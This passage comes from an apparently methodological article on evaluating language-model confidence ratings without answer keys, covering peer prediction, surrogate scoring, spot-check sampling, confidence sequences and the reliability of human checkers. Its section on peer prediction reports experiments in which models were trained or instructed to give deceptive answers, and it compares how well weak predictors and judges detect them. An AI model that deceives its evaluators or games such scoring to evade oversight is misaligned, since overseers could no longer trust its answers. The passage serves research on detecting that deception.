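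1. The predictor estimates the probability of the target's answer before seeing the source's answer. Say this is 30%.
2. It reads the source's answer and makes a new estimate, say 60%.
3. The source's score is ln(0.6) − ln(0.3), or about 0.69. If the estimate had dropped to 15%, the score would have been −0.69.
4. The models swap roles, and each one's scores as the source are averaged over many questions.

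Subtracting the first estimate removes the reward for giving predictable ratings. A model that gave every claim a 4 would score zero, since its ratings would never change the predictor's estimate.

The usual theory assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs about how the reports are related. Under that assumption, a participant does best by reporting honestly if the others do too. But *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) emphasises that the score measures a report's correlation with other reports, not its quality. If the others are dishonest, a participant may gain by being dishonest too.

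A scoring method can encourage honesty without measuring who is right. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested several methods on simulated and real data on students grading each other's work. Compared with simple baselines, the standard methods were mostly poor at identifying the better graders. The methods that did this best were also the easiest for students to exploit, although adding a realistic statistical model of the graders sometimes made methods both better at identifying good graders and harder to exploit.

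### Correcting a score for an unreliable reference

Surrogate scoring rules are designed to estimate the score that a rating would have earned against the truth. They use another rater's verdict as a reference and correct for that rater's errors.

Suppose the reference wrongly says no to a share e₁ of true claims and wrongly says yes to a share e₀ of false ones. Let S(true) and S(false) be the penalties that the rating would receive if the claim were true or false. Liu and Chen's corrected penalties are:

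if the reference says yes: ((1 − e₀) × S(true) − e₁ × S(false)) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

if the reference says no: ((1 − e₁) × S(false) − e₀ × S(true)) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

In the voting example, the error rates are e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1. A rating of 4 has a Brier penalty of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false. The corrected penalty is about −0.02 when the reference answer is yes and 0.55 when it is no. On average, these corrected penalties equal the original ones, even though one of them is negative. For a true claim, the reference answer is yes 80% of the time, and 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 0.55 is 0.09, apart from rounding. For a false claim, the average is 0.49. The corrected scores vary more than ordinary ones, especially when the reference is poor, so the tester needs more claims.

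Liu and Chen also show how to find the error rates without any marked answers. The tester can calculate both error rates from how often one rater says yes, how often two raters both say yes, how often three all do, and whether most of the claims are true. In the voting example, the three rates of saying yes are 52%, 38.8% and 30.8%. They report that the resulting scores ranked people much as the true scores did on seven sets of human judgements, and came close to participants' real Brier scores in a forecasting competition.

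The three figures determine the error rates only if errors are independent given the truth, so this method has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's. The method may work better for people who form their views separately than for language models.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. They collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and had models answer in their own words. A separate model acted as the predictor. The researchers used the answer keys only to check the results.

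In one experiment, researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores to those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Using a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

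Peer prediction also helped detect deception. The researchers instructed some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the predictor's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can't work out the answer alone and so relies more on the source, which means a misleading source harms its predictions more.

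These results are encouraging for catching lies, but less so for identifying correct answers. The correlation between a model's average score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The historian's question falls in the humanities, where the scores were almost unrelated to accuracy.

For individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was at best 0.19, and −0.16 with the largest predictor. When a model of that size judged the answers directly, the correlation reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations tend to be low when one variable has only two values, here right and wrong, but that can't explain the negative correlation.

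The scores also depended on how many participants were deceptive. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter predictor, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

### Why shared misconceptions are the hard case

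In the theory, a participant is honest if it reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If most of the models have learned the same false claim and report it, they are therefore mistaken but not deceptive, and their reports predict each other very well.

In a hypothetical example, three models judge 1,000 claims, of which 600 are true. All three accept every true claim along with 100 popular misconceptions, and reject the rest, so they agree on 700 yeses and 300 noes. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that 70% of the claims are true and that the models make no mistakes. If the models gave a 5 to every claim they accepted, their 5s would appear to be right 100% of the time, but would actually be right 86% of the time (600 of 700).

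Surrogate scoring would treat the models as perfect references. A better-informed fourth model that gave the misconceptions a 1 would get a penalty of 0.81 for each, although the correct penalty is 0.01. It would get 0.01 only if it gave them a 5. Coherence checks wouldn't help either, because a model can pass them by giving a misconception a 5 and its negation a 1.

An informed minority can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. Liu and Chen trace research on peer prediction to the "Bayesian truth serum", which uses that knowledge by asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. The tester then looks for an answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 70% of respondents accept a claim but the average prediction was 85%, rejecting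 it is "surprisingly popular" and more likely to be right. This depends on some respondents knowing both that the claim is false and that most others believe it. There is no such minority if every model learned the same mistake from the same texts.

The tests differ in what they can rule out:

| Test | Assumption | What it can reject | What it can never confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence checks | The tester has the logical relation right | Ratings that can't all be accurate | That any of the ratings is accurate |
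| Dawid and Skene, three raters | Errors are independent given the truth, and raters beat chance | Very little, since nearly any plausible set of votes fits | That the estimated accuracy is right |
| Dawid and Skene, four or more raters | The same | Independence, if the votes don't fit it | Independence, even if the votes do fit it |
| Limits from outside labels | The minimum rates also hold for the unmarked claims | Any accuracy outside the limits | Which value inside the limits is right |
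| Peer prediction | Other reports are informative about the truth | Ratings that don't help to predict other reports | That what the reports share is knowledge and not a misconception |
| Surrogate scoring | The reference's error rates are right | Stated probabilities that score worse than a constant | That the reference's errors aren't shared with the model |

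## Choosing how many answers to check by hand, and which

Tests that need no answer key can expose bad ratings, but confirming good ones requires finding out whether at least some of the claims are true. In a spot check, a person, called the checker, judges a small sample of a model's answers. We assume for now that the checker is always right. The result still depends on how many claims the checker judges and how the tester chose them.

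### What thirty checks without an error show

Suppose the checker looks at thirty random claims rated 5 and finds no errors. If 9.5% of all the 5s were wrong, a sample of thirty would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a higher error rate, a clean sample would be less likely. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore 9.5%, so the test only just supports the claim that 5s are right at least 90% of the time.

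For n checks without an error, the bound is:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred checks with no errors lower the bound to 3%, and reaching 1% takes about 300. A single error among the thirty checks would raise the bound from 9.5% to about 15%.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events detected" doesn't show that a drug is free of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups. Only the checks in that subgroup count, so if the thirty claims were drawn from all 1,000 in the invented example, only about eight would be 5s, and the bound for the 5s alone would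 be 31%.

The formula assumes an unlimited number of claims, but the example has only 250 rated 5. If 30 checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that at most 22 of the 250 (8.8%) are wrong.

### How many checks it takes to compare two ratings

Suppose 70% of a model's 4s and 80% of its 5s are correct. *Statistical primer* gives the usual formula for the number of checks needed at each rating to detect such a difference:

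n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and p is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives 293, so the tester needs roughly 290 checks at each rating. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so telling 75% from 80% would take about 1,090 checks at each rating.

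The example has only 250 claims rated 5, so the tester can't check 290. But if the tester only wants to compare these 250 claims with the 400 rated 4, and not to assess the model's ratings in general, about 150 checks at each rating are enough, because they cover a large part of each group.

A hundred checks spread in proportion to how often each rating occurs would give 5 checks to the 1s, 10 to the 2s, 20 to the 3s, 40 to the 4s and 25 to the 5s. If one of the five 1s checked is correct, the 95% interval for the accuracy of all the 1s runs from 4% to 62%, which is too wide to be much use.

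### Why checking the suspicious claims gives the wrong answer

Someone looking for errors should start with the claims rated 1 or 2, since 100 of those 150 are wrong under key A. But checking only those claims would give far too low an estimate of overall accuracy, because 33% of them are correct, compared with 72% of all 1,000.

Checking only claims rated 1 or 2 also gives a false picture of the ratings. Suppose the tester treats those ratings as warnings. Every claim the checker saw had a warning, so the warnings seem to flag all the errors and all the correct claims. They actually flag 100 of 280 errors (36%) and 50 of 720 correct claims (7%).

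Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same pair of errors when only patients with a positive test get the definitive examination. In prostate cancer screening, for example, doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood test result is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. A review cited in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

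Statisticians can correct for the bias if some patients with negative tests were examined anyway. But the corrections are inadequate when the test missed few cases, according to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A tester who checked 25 of the 250 claims rated 5 would have the same problem. Each error found would count as ten, so one more or one fewer by luck would noticeably change the estimated share of errors that the warnings catch.

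Choosing striking claims to check is worse, because a claim that surprises the checker is probably more likely to be wrong than other claims with the same rating. Even the measured accuracy at each rating is then too low. Weighting can't correct this, because nobody knows how likely the checker was to pick each claim.

A tester can still check some claims at a higher rate than others. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, require every item to have a known, nonzero chance of being checked. Each checked item is then weighted by the inverse of that chance. If the tester checks one in ten claims rated 5 and one in two rated 1, each checked 5 counts as ten claims and each checked 1 as two.

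### Random checks within each rating

The simplest way to do this is to pick claims at random within each rating and weight the results by the size of each group:

estimated accuracy = sum over ratings of (claims with that rating / all claims) × (share correct among those checked)

Suppose the checker looks at 20 claims at each rating, from 1 to 5, and finds 4, 8, 12, 16 and 18 correct. The plain average is 58%. The weighted estimate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.10 × 40% + 0.20 × 60% + 0.40 × 80% + 0.25 × 90%, or 71.5%, close to the true 72% under key A.

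Choi, Kuai and colleagues emphasise in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) that this estimator doesn't need calibrated ratings. The ratings only sort the claims into groups, and random selection within each group makes the estimate right on average. This would hold even if the model used the scale upside down. Under key B, where the ratings are worthless, the estimate would still be right on average, but sorting the claims would make it no more precise.

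Random selection is essential because, without it, the marks are very weak evidence about the unchecked claims, as the earlier example of the 80 marked 4s showed.

The typical error of the estimate is the square root of its variance:

variance = sum over ratings of (group's share of all claims)² × (1 − fraction of the group checked) × p(1 − p) / number checked

where p is the accuracy at that rating. The table applies this to 100 checks under key A, along with the equivalent formula for the difference between two ratings.

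| Typical error, in percentage points | Checks in proportion (5, 10, 20, 40, 25) | 20 checks at each rating |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Difference between the 1s and the 5s | 17.9 | 9.1 |
| Difference between the 4s and the 5s | 7.9 | 10.5 |

Proportional checks are better for estimating overall accuracy, because the 4s make up 40% of the claims and an error in their estimated accuracy affects the overall estimate eight times as much as the same error for the 1s. Equal checks are better for comparing the 1s with the 5s, because proportional checking gives the 1s only five checks, which is too few for a useful comparison. Equal checks are worse for comparing the 4s with the 5s, since they leave fewer checks for both. A tester who mainly cares about one pair of ratings should give those two about the same number of checks and the others only a few.

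### How much the allocation matters with a real model

Choi and colleagues compared these allocations using GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The model had stated a probability from 1 to 100 that each answer was correct. The researchers sorted the answers by this probability into five equal bands, like the provisional bands for a five-point scale, and merged neighbouring bands until each had at least 25 answers. They had the answer key, so they could simulate 5,000 spot checks for each allocation and measure how far the estimates were from the true accuracy of 80.54%.

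With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence band got the same number of checks and 2.46 when checks were proportional to band size. The best possible allocation, which requires knowing each band's accuracy in advance, had an error of 2.41. By the usual formula, a plain random sample of 200 answers would have an error of about 2.8. Proportional checks therefore needed about a fifth fewer labels than a random sample for the same error. Equal checks did much worse than a random sample because most answers fell in one or two bands, and too many labels went to the sparse ones.

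Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, also recommend starting with proportional checks and a weighted average. They formed the groups from automated judges' scores and treated human judgements already collected by other researchers as the truth. Across eight comparisons based on people's preferences, squared error was 7% to 62% higher without score groups than with them. But adding groups can also make the results worse. In one case, dividing 100 labels among 40 groups left 30 of the groups with only two labels each, and coarser groups worked better.

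In theory, it is best to check more answers from groups that are large and have accuracy close to 50%, since a group that is almost all right or all wrong needs few checks. When Liu and colleagues used the scores to guess which groups needed more checks, the results across 19 question-answering systems ranged from a 49.5% fall in squared error to a 71.7% rise. In the worst case, the scores in the top group were close to 1, so the rule cut its checks from 25 to 5, but people had approved only 77% of the answers. A tester who skips answers rated 5 because the model seems sure of them risks the same mistake.

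A safer way to adjust the allocation is to run a pilot. In Choi and colleagues' plan, the tester starts with ten random checks in each group and uses the results to allocate the rest. Simply pooling the two stages tends to overestimate accuracy in a group that is mostly correct. If the ten pilot checks of the 5s find no errors, the tester adds few checks there, and the lucky result keeps most of its weight. If they find several errors, the tester adds more checks, which dilute the unlucky result. In Liu and colleagues' tests with pilots, 95% intervals from pooled data contained the truth only 88% to 94% of the time.

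The solution is to count the pilot claims exactly and use only the second stage to estimate the rest:

estimated correct claims = correct in pilot + (claims not in pilot × second-stage accuracy)

Suppose the model gives 250 answers a rating of 5. If 9 of the 10 checked in the pilot are correct, and 38 of 40 more drawn from the remaining 240 are correct, the estimated number of correct answers among all 250 is 9 + 240 × 0.95 = 237.

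### When an automated judge saves human work

A second model could judge all 1,000 claims, and the tester would then need human labels only to measure and correct the judge's errors. Choi and colleagues worked out the condition under which this would take fewer human labels than checking a plain random sample. They had eight models judge each other's answers, which gave 56 pairings. The condition was idealised in the judge's favour, because it assumed unlimited free verdicts and the best possible mix of correct and incorrect answers for measuring the judge's errors, although nobody knows which answers are correct before checking them.

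Only 6 of the 56 pairings met this condition on MMLU-Pro. None did on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images.

A judge's usefulness depends on how much more often it approves correct answers than wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of many judges that seemed accurate. It graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. About 80% of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge that approved every one would have been 80% accurate and provided no information. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, would have saved about 31% of the human labels.

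These results are evidence against replacing human checks with a judge's verdicts, but the judge can still help organise those checks. A tester can group claims by the judge's scores, as Liu and colleagues did, and have humans check a random sample from each group. The judge's mistakes then can't bias the estimate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the rate of human checks saves the most when the judge predicts human ratings well for a large share of the items and poorly for the rest.

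### Stopping early

Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable when a tester, to save time on slow human checks, looks at the results along the way and stops once they seem clear. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits and recalculated a nominal 95% interval after each of 3,000 items. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits.

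A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving an interval after each check, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the truth. The tester can stop at any point, for any reason, without invalidating the result. In the same simulation, all the intervals in the sequence contained the truth in 99.5% of the audits, but they were wider.

Ameur and colleagues' version doesn't apply when the tester draws from a small fixed set, such as 1,000 claims. One by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, does. For claims that are either right or wrong, it works like this:

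1. Give equal weight to every possible number of correct claims, from 0 to 1,000.
2. After each random check, update the weights with Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of numbers that made the result likely and lowers the others.
3. Keep every number that still has more than a twentieth of its starting weight. These numbers form the current interval.

The starting weights don't have to be equal. A bad choice made before the first check widens the intervals but doesn't affect the guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the method with an urn of 650 green balls and 350 red ones. In their run, 61 draws were enough to conclude that most of the balls were green. A tester who only wanted to know whether most of 1,000 claims were correct might be able to stop about as early.

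Being free to stop checking leaves the tester with a looser limit on the number of errors. After thirty checks of the 250 claims rated 5 that find no errors, this method still can't rule out 45 errors (18%), while a tester who had committed to exactly thirty checks could rule out more than 22 (8.8%).

Good groups can reduce the number of checks needed. Similar methods are already used to audit elections, and *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) extended them to audits that are more likely to check some items than others. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, applied this approach to 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. They grouped the records by species label and camera station, then used the errors found so far to decide which group to check next. Inaccurate predictions led to extra checks but didn't invalidate the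 intervals.

| Method | Checks to estimate the error rate within 2 points |
|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' confidence sequence | 603 (median) |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's confidence sequence | 4,021 (median) |
| Fixed sample, guaranteed interval | 4,154 |
| Fixed sample, approximate interval | 1,481 |

The saving was so large partly because errors clustered strongly by camera. On two of Lin and colleagues' other three datasets, the approximate interval with a fixed sample needed fewer checks than their method, though it had the unrealistic advantage of being given the true variance. If a model's errors cluster by topic, a tester could group the claims by topic as well as by rating.

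### A sampling plan for the 1,000 claims

Suppose the tester can afford 200 checks and wants to know both the overall accuracy and whether claims rated 4 or 5 are more accurate than those rated 1 to 3. A compromise between equal and proportional checks suits both aims:

| Rating | Claims | Checks | Claims that each check stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 200 | 35 | 5.7 |
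| 4 | 400 | 60 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 250 | 50 | 5 |

1. Before any checks, write down these numbers, the rule for marking a claim correct, and the main comparison.
2. Use a random number generator to shuffle the claims within each rating, and check them from the top of each list. Don't replace a difficult claim with an easier one. If the checker can't settle it, calculate the results twice, once with all such claims counted as correct and once with all of them counted as wrong.
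3. Wait until all 200 checks are finished before calculating anything, unless the plan specified a confidence sequence from the start.
4. Weight the results by group size, including when merging ratings. Among the claims rated 4 or 5, for example, the 4s count for 400/650.
5. Check as many other suspicious claims as time allows and correct any errors, but leave these extra checks out of the estimates.

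Under key A, the typical error for overall accuracy would be 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for proportional checks. Claims rated 4 or 5 are 36 points more accurate than the rest under key A, but no more accurate under key B. The plan would measure that difference with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, which is almost always enough to distinguish the two keys.

It would have only about an even chance of showing that the 5s are more accurate than the 4s, even though their true accuracies under key A are 92% and 80%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 90 checks at each of those two ratings, leaving only about 20 for the other three.

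## How far to trust the human checker

The sampling plan for the 1,000 claims works only if the checker is always right. Real checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, and checking more claims doesn't remove those mistakes.

### How many planted errors experts catch

One way to measure a checker's mistakes is to plant errors and count how many the checker notices. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with people checking an automated judge, which grades teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience first graded 12 videos themselves. They then saw the judge's grades and reasons, and rated their agreement with each grade from 1 to 5. The researchers had changed some grades by at least two points. They warned the participants that the judge could be wrong, but didn't tell them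 about the planted errors.

If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also objected to 10% of the correct grades, meaning those within a point of the reference grade. Larger errors were easier to spot. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones, so they still missed 45% of the cases where the judge had in effect swapped the best grade for the worst.

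There were only 26 planted errors. The researchers had dropped any that required knowledge from outside the video, so real errors might be harder to catch. But grades for teaching are partly a matter of taste, and the reference grades came from one researcher who had seen the judge's comments. The results hardly changed when Dong and colleagues used the experts' average grades as the reference. Checkers of factual claims could do much better or much worse, so the 44% and 10% are only illustrative below.

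A whole panel of experts can miss an error. One video on meiosis, a kind of cell division, said that DNA is copied during the first stage of division, but it is copied before division begins. In the first round, all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The automated judge flagged the mistake.

### Why a careful check can miss the error

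Checkers can also miss errors in work they understand. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the six, the code had a defect but passed the tests provided. The participants knew that passing didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, but often the wrong one. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but it ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise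 what it meant.

The participants also rated their confidence in the finished code from 1 to 5, and these ratings were little better than the models' ratings that a checker is supposed to test. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. In the first round of tasks, their average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. Time spent was a better guide to whether they had caught it. They averaged 5.8 minutes when they missed the defect and 10.8 when they fixed it, although part of that difference is the time it takes to make the fix. A checker's confidence is therefore not enough reason for a tester to treat the verdict as settled.

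### Research can strengthen a wrong belief

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more time and access to sources help checkers, with 106 paid freelancers and 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants gave a first guess, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy was 75%.

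Participants were on average more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Offering some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's reasoning. In the Lojban example, a participant might confirm in a dictionary that a word means "cry" and take this as support for the whole translation.

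The participants' final answers were right 73–74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every answer from the model. Ten other people who did the research without seeing the model's answers were also right 73% of the time. That group is too small for a firm comparison, but two of its members did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them.

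A checker's independence from the model is worth protecting even if it doesn't make the checker more accurate. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time. If the checker always defers to it, their agreement adds no information, and their shared answer is still right 75% of the time. If the checker is instead right 73% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's, the two will agree on 61.5% of two-option questions, and their shared answer will be right 89% of the time.

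### Where human judgement still adds something

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often people are right when a model is wrong. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online workers questions from nine collections, covering expert knowledge, factual searches, long documents and the detection of deception. Leaving out one collection that was too easy for the model, the model was right 68.9% of the time, a single worker 43.5%, and the majority of three to five workers 49.9%.

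The model was wrong and the workers right on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have gained at most about nine points over the model alone. The best practical method, which compared the model's confidence with the workers', gained 0.4 points, too little for the study to distinguish from chance. It failed partly because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. On the deception questions, that confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

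Showing people the model's suggestions helped mostly when the model was right. Some workers saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

Lay workers did slightly better than GPT-5-mini at spotting hidden agendas in conversations (83.3% compared with 81.7%). They noticed manipulation, while the model detected technical threats. Specialists might add much more on expert questions. But GPT-5-mini is well behind the current best models, so a lay checker today would probably have less to add on most of these tasks. It makes sense to choose checkers who have something the model lacks, such as access to an archive or experience of the subject.

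### Correcting for an imperfect checker

A tester who knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake can use the same correction as for an imperfect stand-in outcome:

true accuracy = (acceptance rate − rate of accepting wrong answers) / (rate of accepting right answers − rate of accepting wrong answers)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, credit this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

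A checker with the error rates from the teaching-video study accepts 90% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones. If 80% of a model's answers are right, that checker will accept 83.2% of all its answers (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 56%).

| True accuracy | Accepted by a perfect checker | Accepted by this checker |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 83.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 76.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 56% |

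If a model's 5s are right 80% of the time and its 3s 60%, a checker who accepts 90% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones will accept 83.2% of the 5s and 76.4% of the 3s. The 20-point difference shrinks to about 7 points, and a tester who took the checker's verdicts at face value would think the ratings were almost useless. Correcting for the checker's errors recovers the true figures. For the 5s, (83.2 − 56) / (90 − 56) is 0.8.

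But the correction can't recover the lost precision, because dividing by 0.34 roughly triples any chance error in the acceptance rate. The variance of the corrected estimate is:

variance = (A(1 − A)/n + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × w(1 − w)/m₀) / (r − w)²

Here A is the checker's acceptance rate over n checks, t is the estimated true accuracy, and r and w are the rates at which the checker accepts right and wrong answers, measured on m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones. With 200 random checks and a true accuracy of 80%, a perfect checker would give a typical error of 2.8 percentage points. With this checker, the typical error is 7.8 points if the tester knows r and w exactly. It rises to 10.9 points if the tester has estimated them from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, which gives a 95% margin of about 21 points either way.

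Finding no errors in thirty checks is also weaker evidence when the checker is imperfect. If the checker never rejects a right answer but catches only 44% of wrong ones, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 9.5% to about 22%.

If the checker accepts wrong answers nearly as often as right ones, the divisor is close to zero and the estimate becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. The formula can also give impossible results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. For that batch, the formula gives a defect share of zero or less, whatever error rates the tester enters.

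With a good checker, the correction is usually small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made the same criticism. The model correctly classified 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs. At those rates, a raw match rate of 20% hardly changes, but a raw rate of 5% falls to about 2%, because false matches make up much of a small total. The study reports both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see the size of the correction.

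### Why the correction needs known answers

The acceptance rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns: the true accuracy, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers, and the rate at which the checker accepts wrong ones. An acceptance rate of 83.2% fits a perfect checker and an accuracy of 83.2%, the checker above and an accuracy of 80%, or a checker who accepts 76.4% of wrong answers and an accuracy of only 50%. To measure the checker's two rates, the tester has to give the checker some answers known to be right and some known to be wrong.

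Lee and colleagues designed their method for automated judges and treat human verdicts as the truth. When the method is used to test a human checker, the known answers have to come from a more reliable source, such as an official record or a specialist with unlimited time, rather than from another checker of the same kind.

The known-answer set doesn't need the same share of right answers as the real claims, but the checker has to accept wrong answers and reject right ones at the same rates on both. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if errors depend on the kind of item, error rates measured on a convenient set of examples will give the wrong correction.

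As with stand-in outcomes, the correction also fails if the checker's error rates depend on the rating. Suppose 60% of a model's 3s and 60% of its 5s are right, so the ratings are useless. The checker accepts 90% of right answers at both ratings, but catches 44% of the wrong 3s and only 20% of the wrong 5s. It therefore accepts 76.4% of the 3s and 86% of the 5s. If the tester corrects both figures using the checker's error rates on the 3s, the tester gets estimates of 60% for the 3s and 88% for the 5s, which makes the useless ratings look informative.

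### Keeping the checker independent

A checker who sees a 5 may look less hard for an error, so claims rated 5 would seem correct more often than they are. The tester should therefore hide the ratings and mix claims with different ratings. This is easy, but the wording of a claim can still reveal the model's confidence. A checker can guess that "drought certainly caused the famine" has a higher rating than "drought may have caused the famine". The tester can remove "certainly" to hide the clue, but can't remove "may have" without changing the claim.

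It also helps if the checker researches the question and writes down an answer before seeing the model's. A quick guess isn't enough, because the freelancers in the GPT-4 experiment had made one and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. To check a claim such as "the city fell in 1190 BC", the tester can ask the checker when the city fell. This takes longer than reviewing the model's answer, and it is less practical for an answer with dozens of claims.

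If the checker has to see the model's answer, the tester can also provide arguments for the alternatives. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four questions with an older model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These people were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall.

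### Planting errors among the real claims

Planting errors lets the tester measure how often a checker catches them during the actual work. The tester takes claims that a reliable source has confirmed, changes a date or a name in some of them, and mixes all of them in with the claims being tested. The altered claims show how often the checker accepts wrong answers, and the unaltered ones show how often it accepts right ones. The tester then leaves both kinds out of the estimate of the model's accuracy.

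Measuring one person's catch rate takes a lot of planted errors. With 26, a catch rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. To allow for a checker who is more lenient towards answers with high ratings, the tester would need a separate set of planted errors for each rating, or at least for the high and low ones.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers, and judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. A checker could notice the poor fit without understanding the mistake.

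Missing information may be the hardest kind of error to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Human checkers may have the same problem, since a deletion leaves no false sentence to notice. A tester who plants only wrong dates and names will probably overestimate how well a checker finds omissions. Nobody knows how closely Litvak's mix of errors resembles the errors in real papers.

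Telling checkers about an error they missed might make them more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When a task with correct code came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The second result comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that the extra care fades quickly.

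### Using several checkers

The benefit of extra checkers depends on how the tester combines their verdicts. The figures in the table hold if each checker catches 44% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and if the checkers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule for rejecting an answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | How a 20-point difference in accuracy looks |
|---|---|---|---|
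| One checker objects | 44% | 10% | 7 points |
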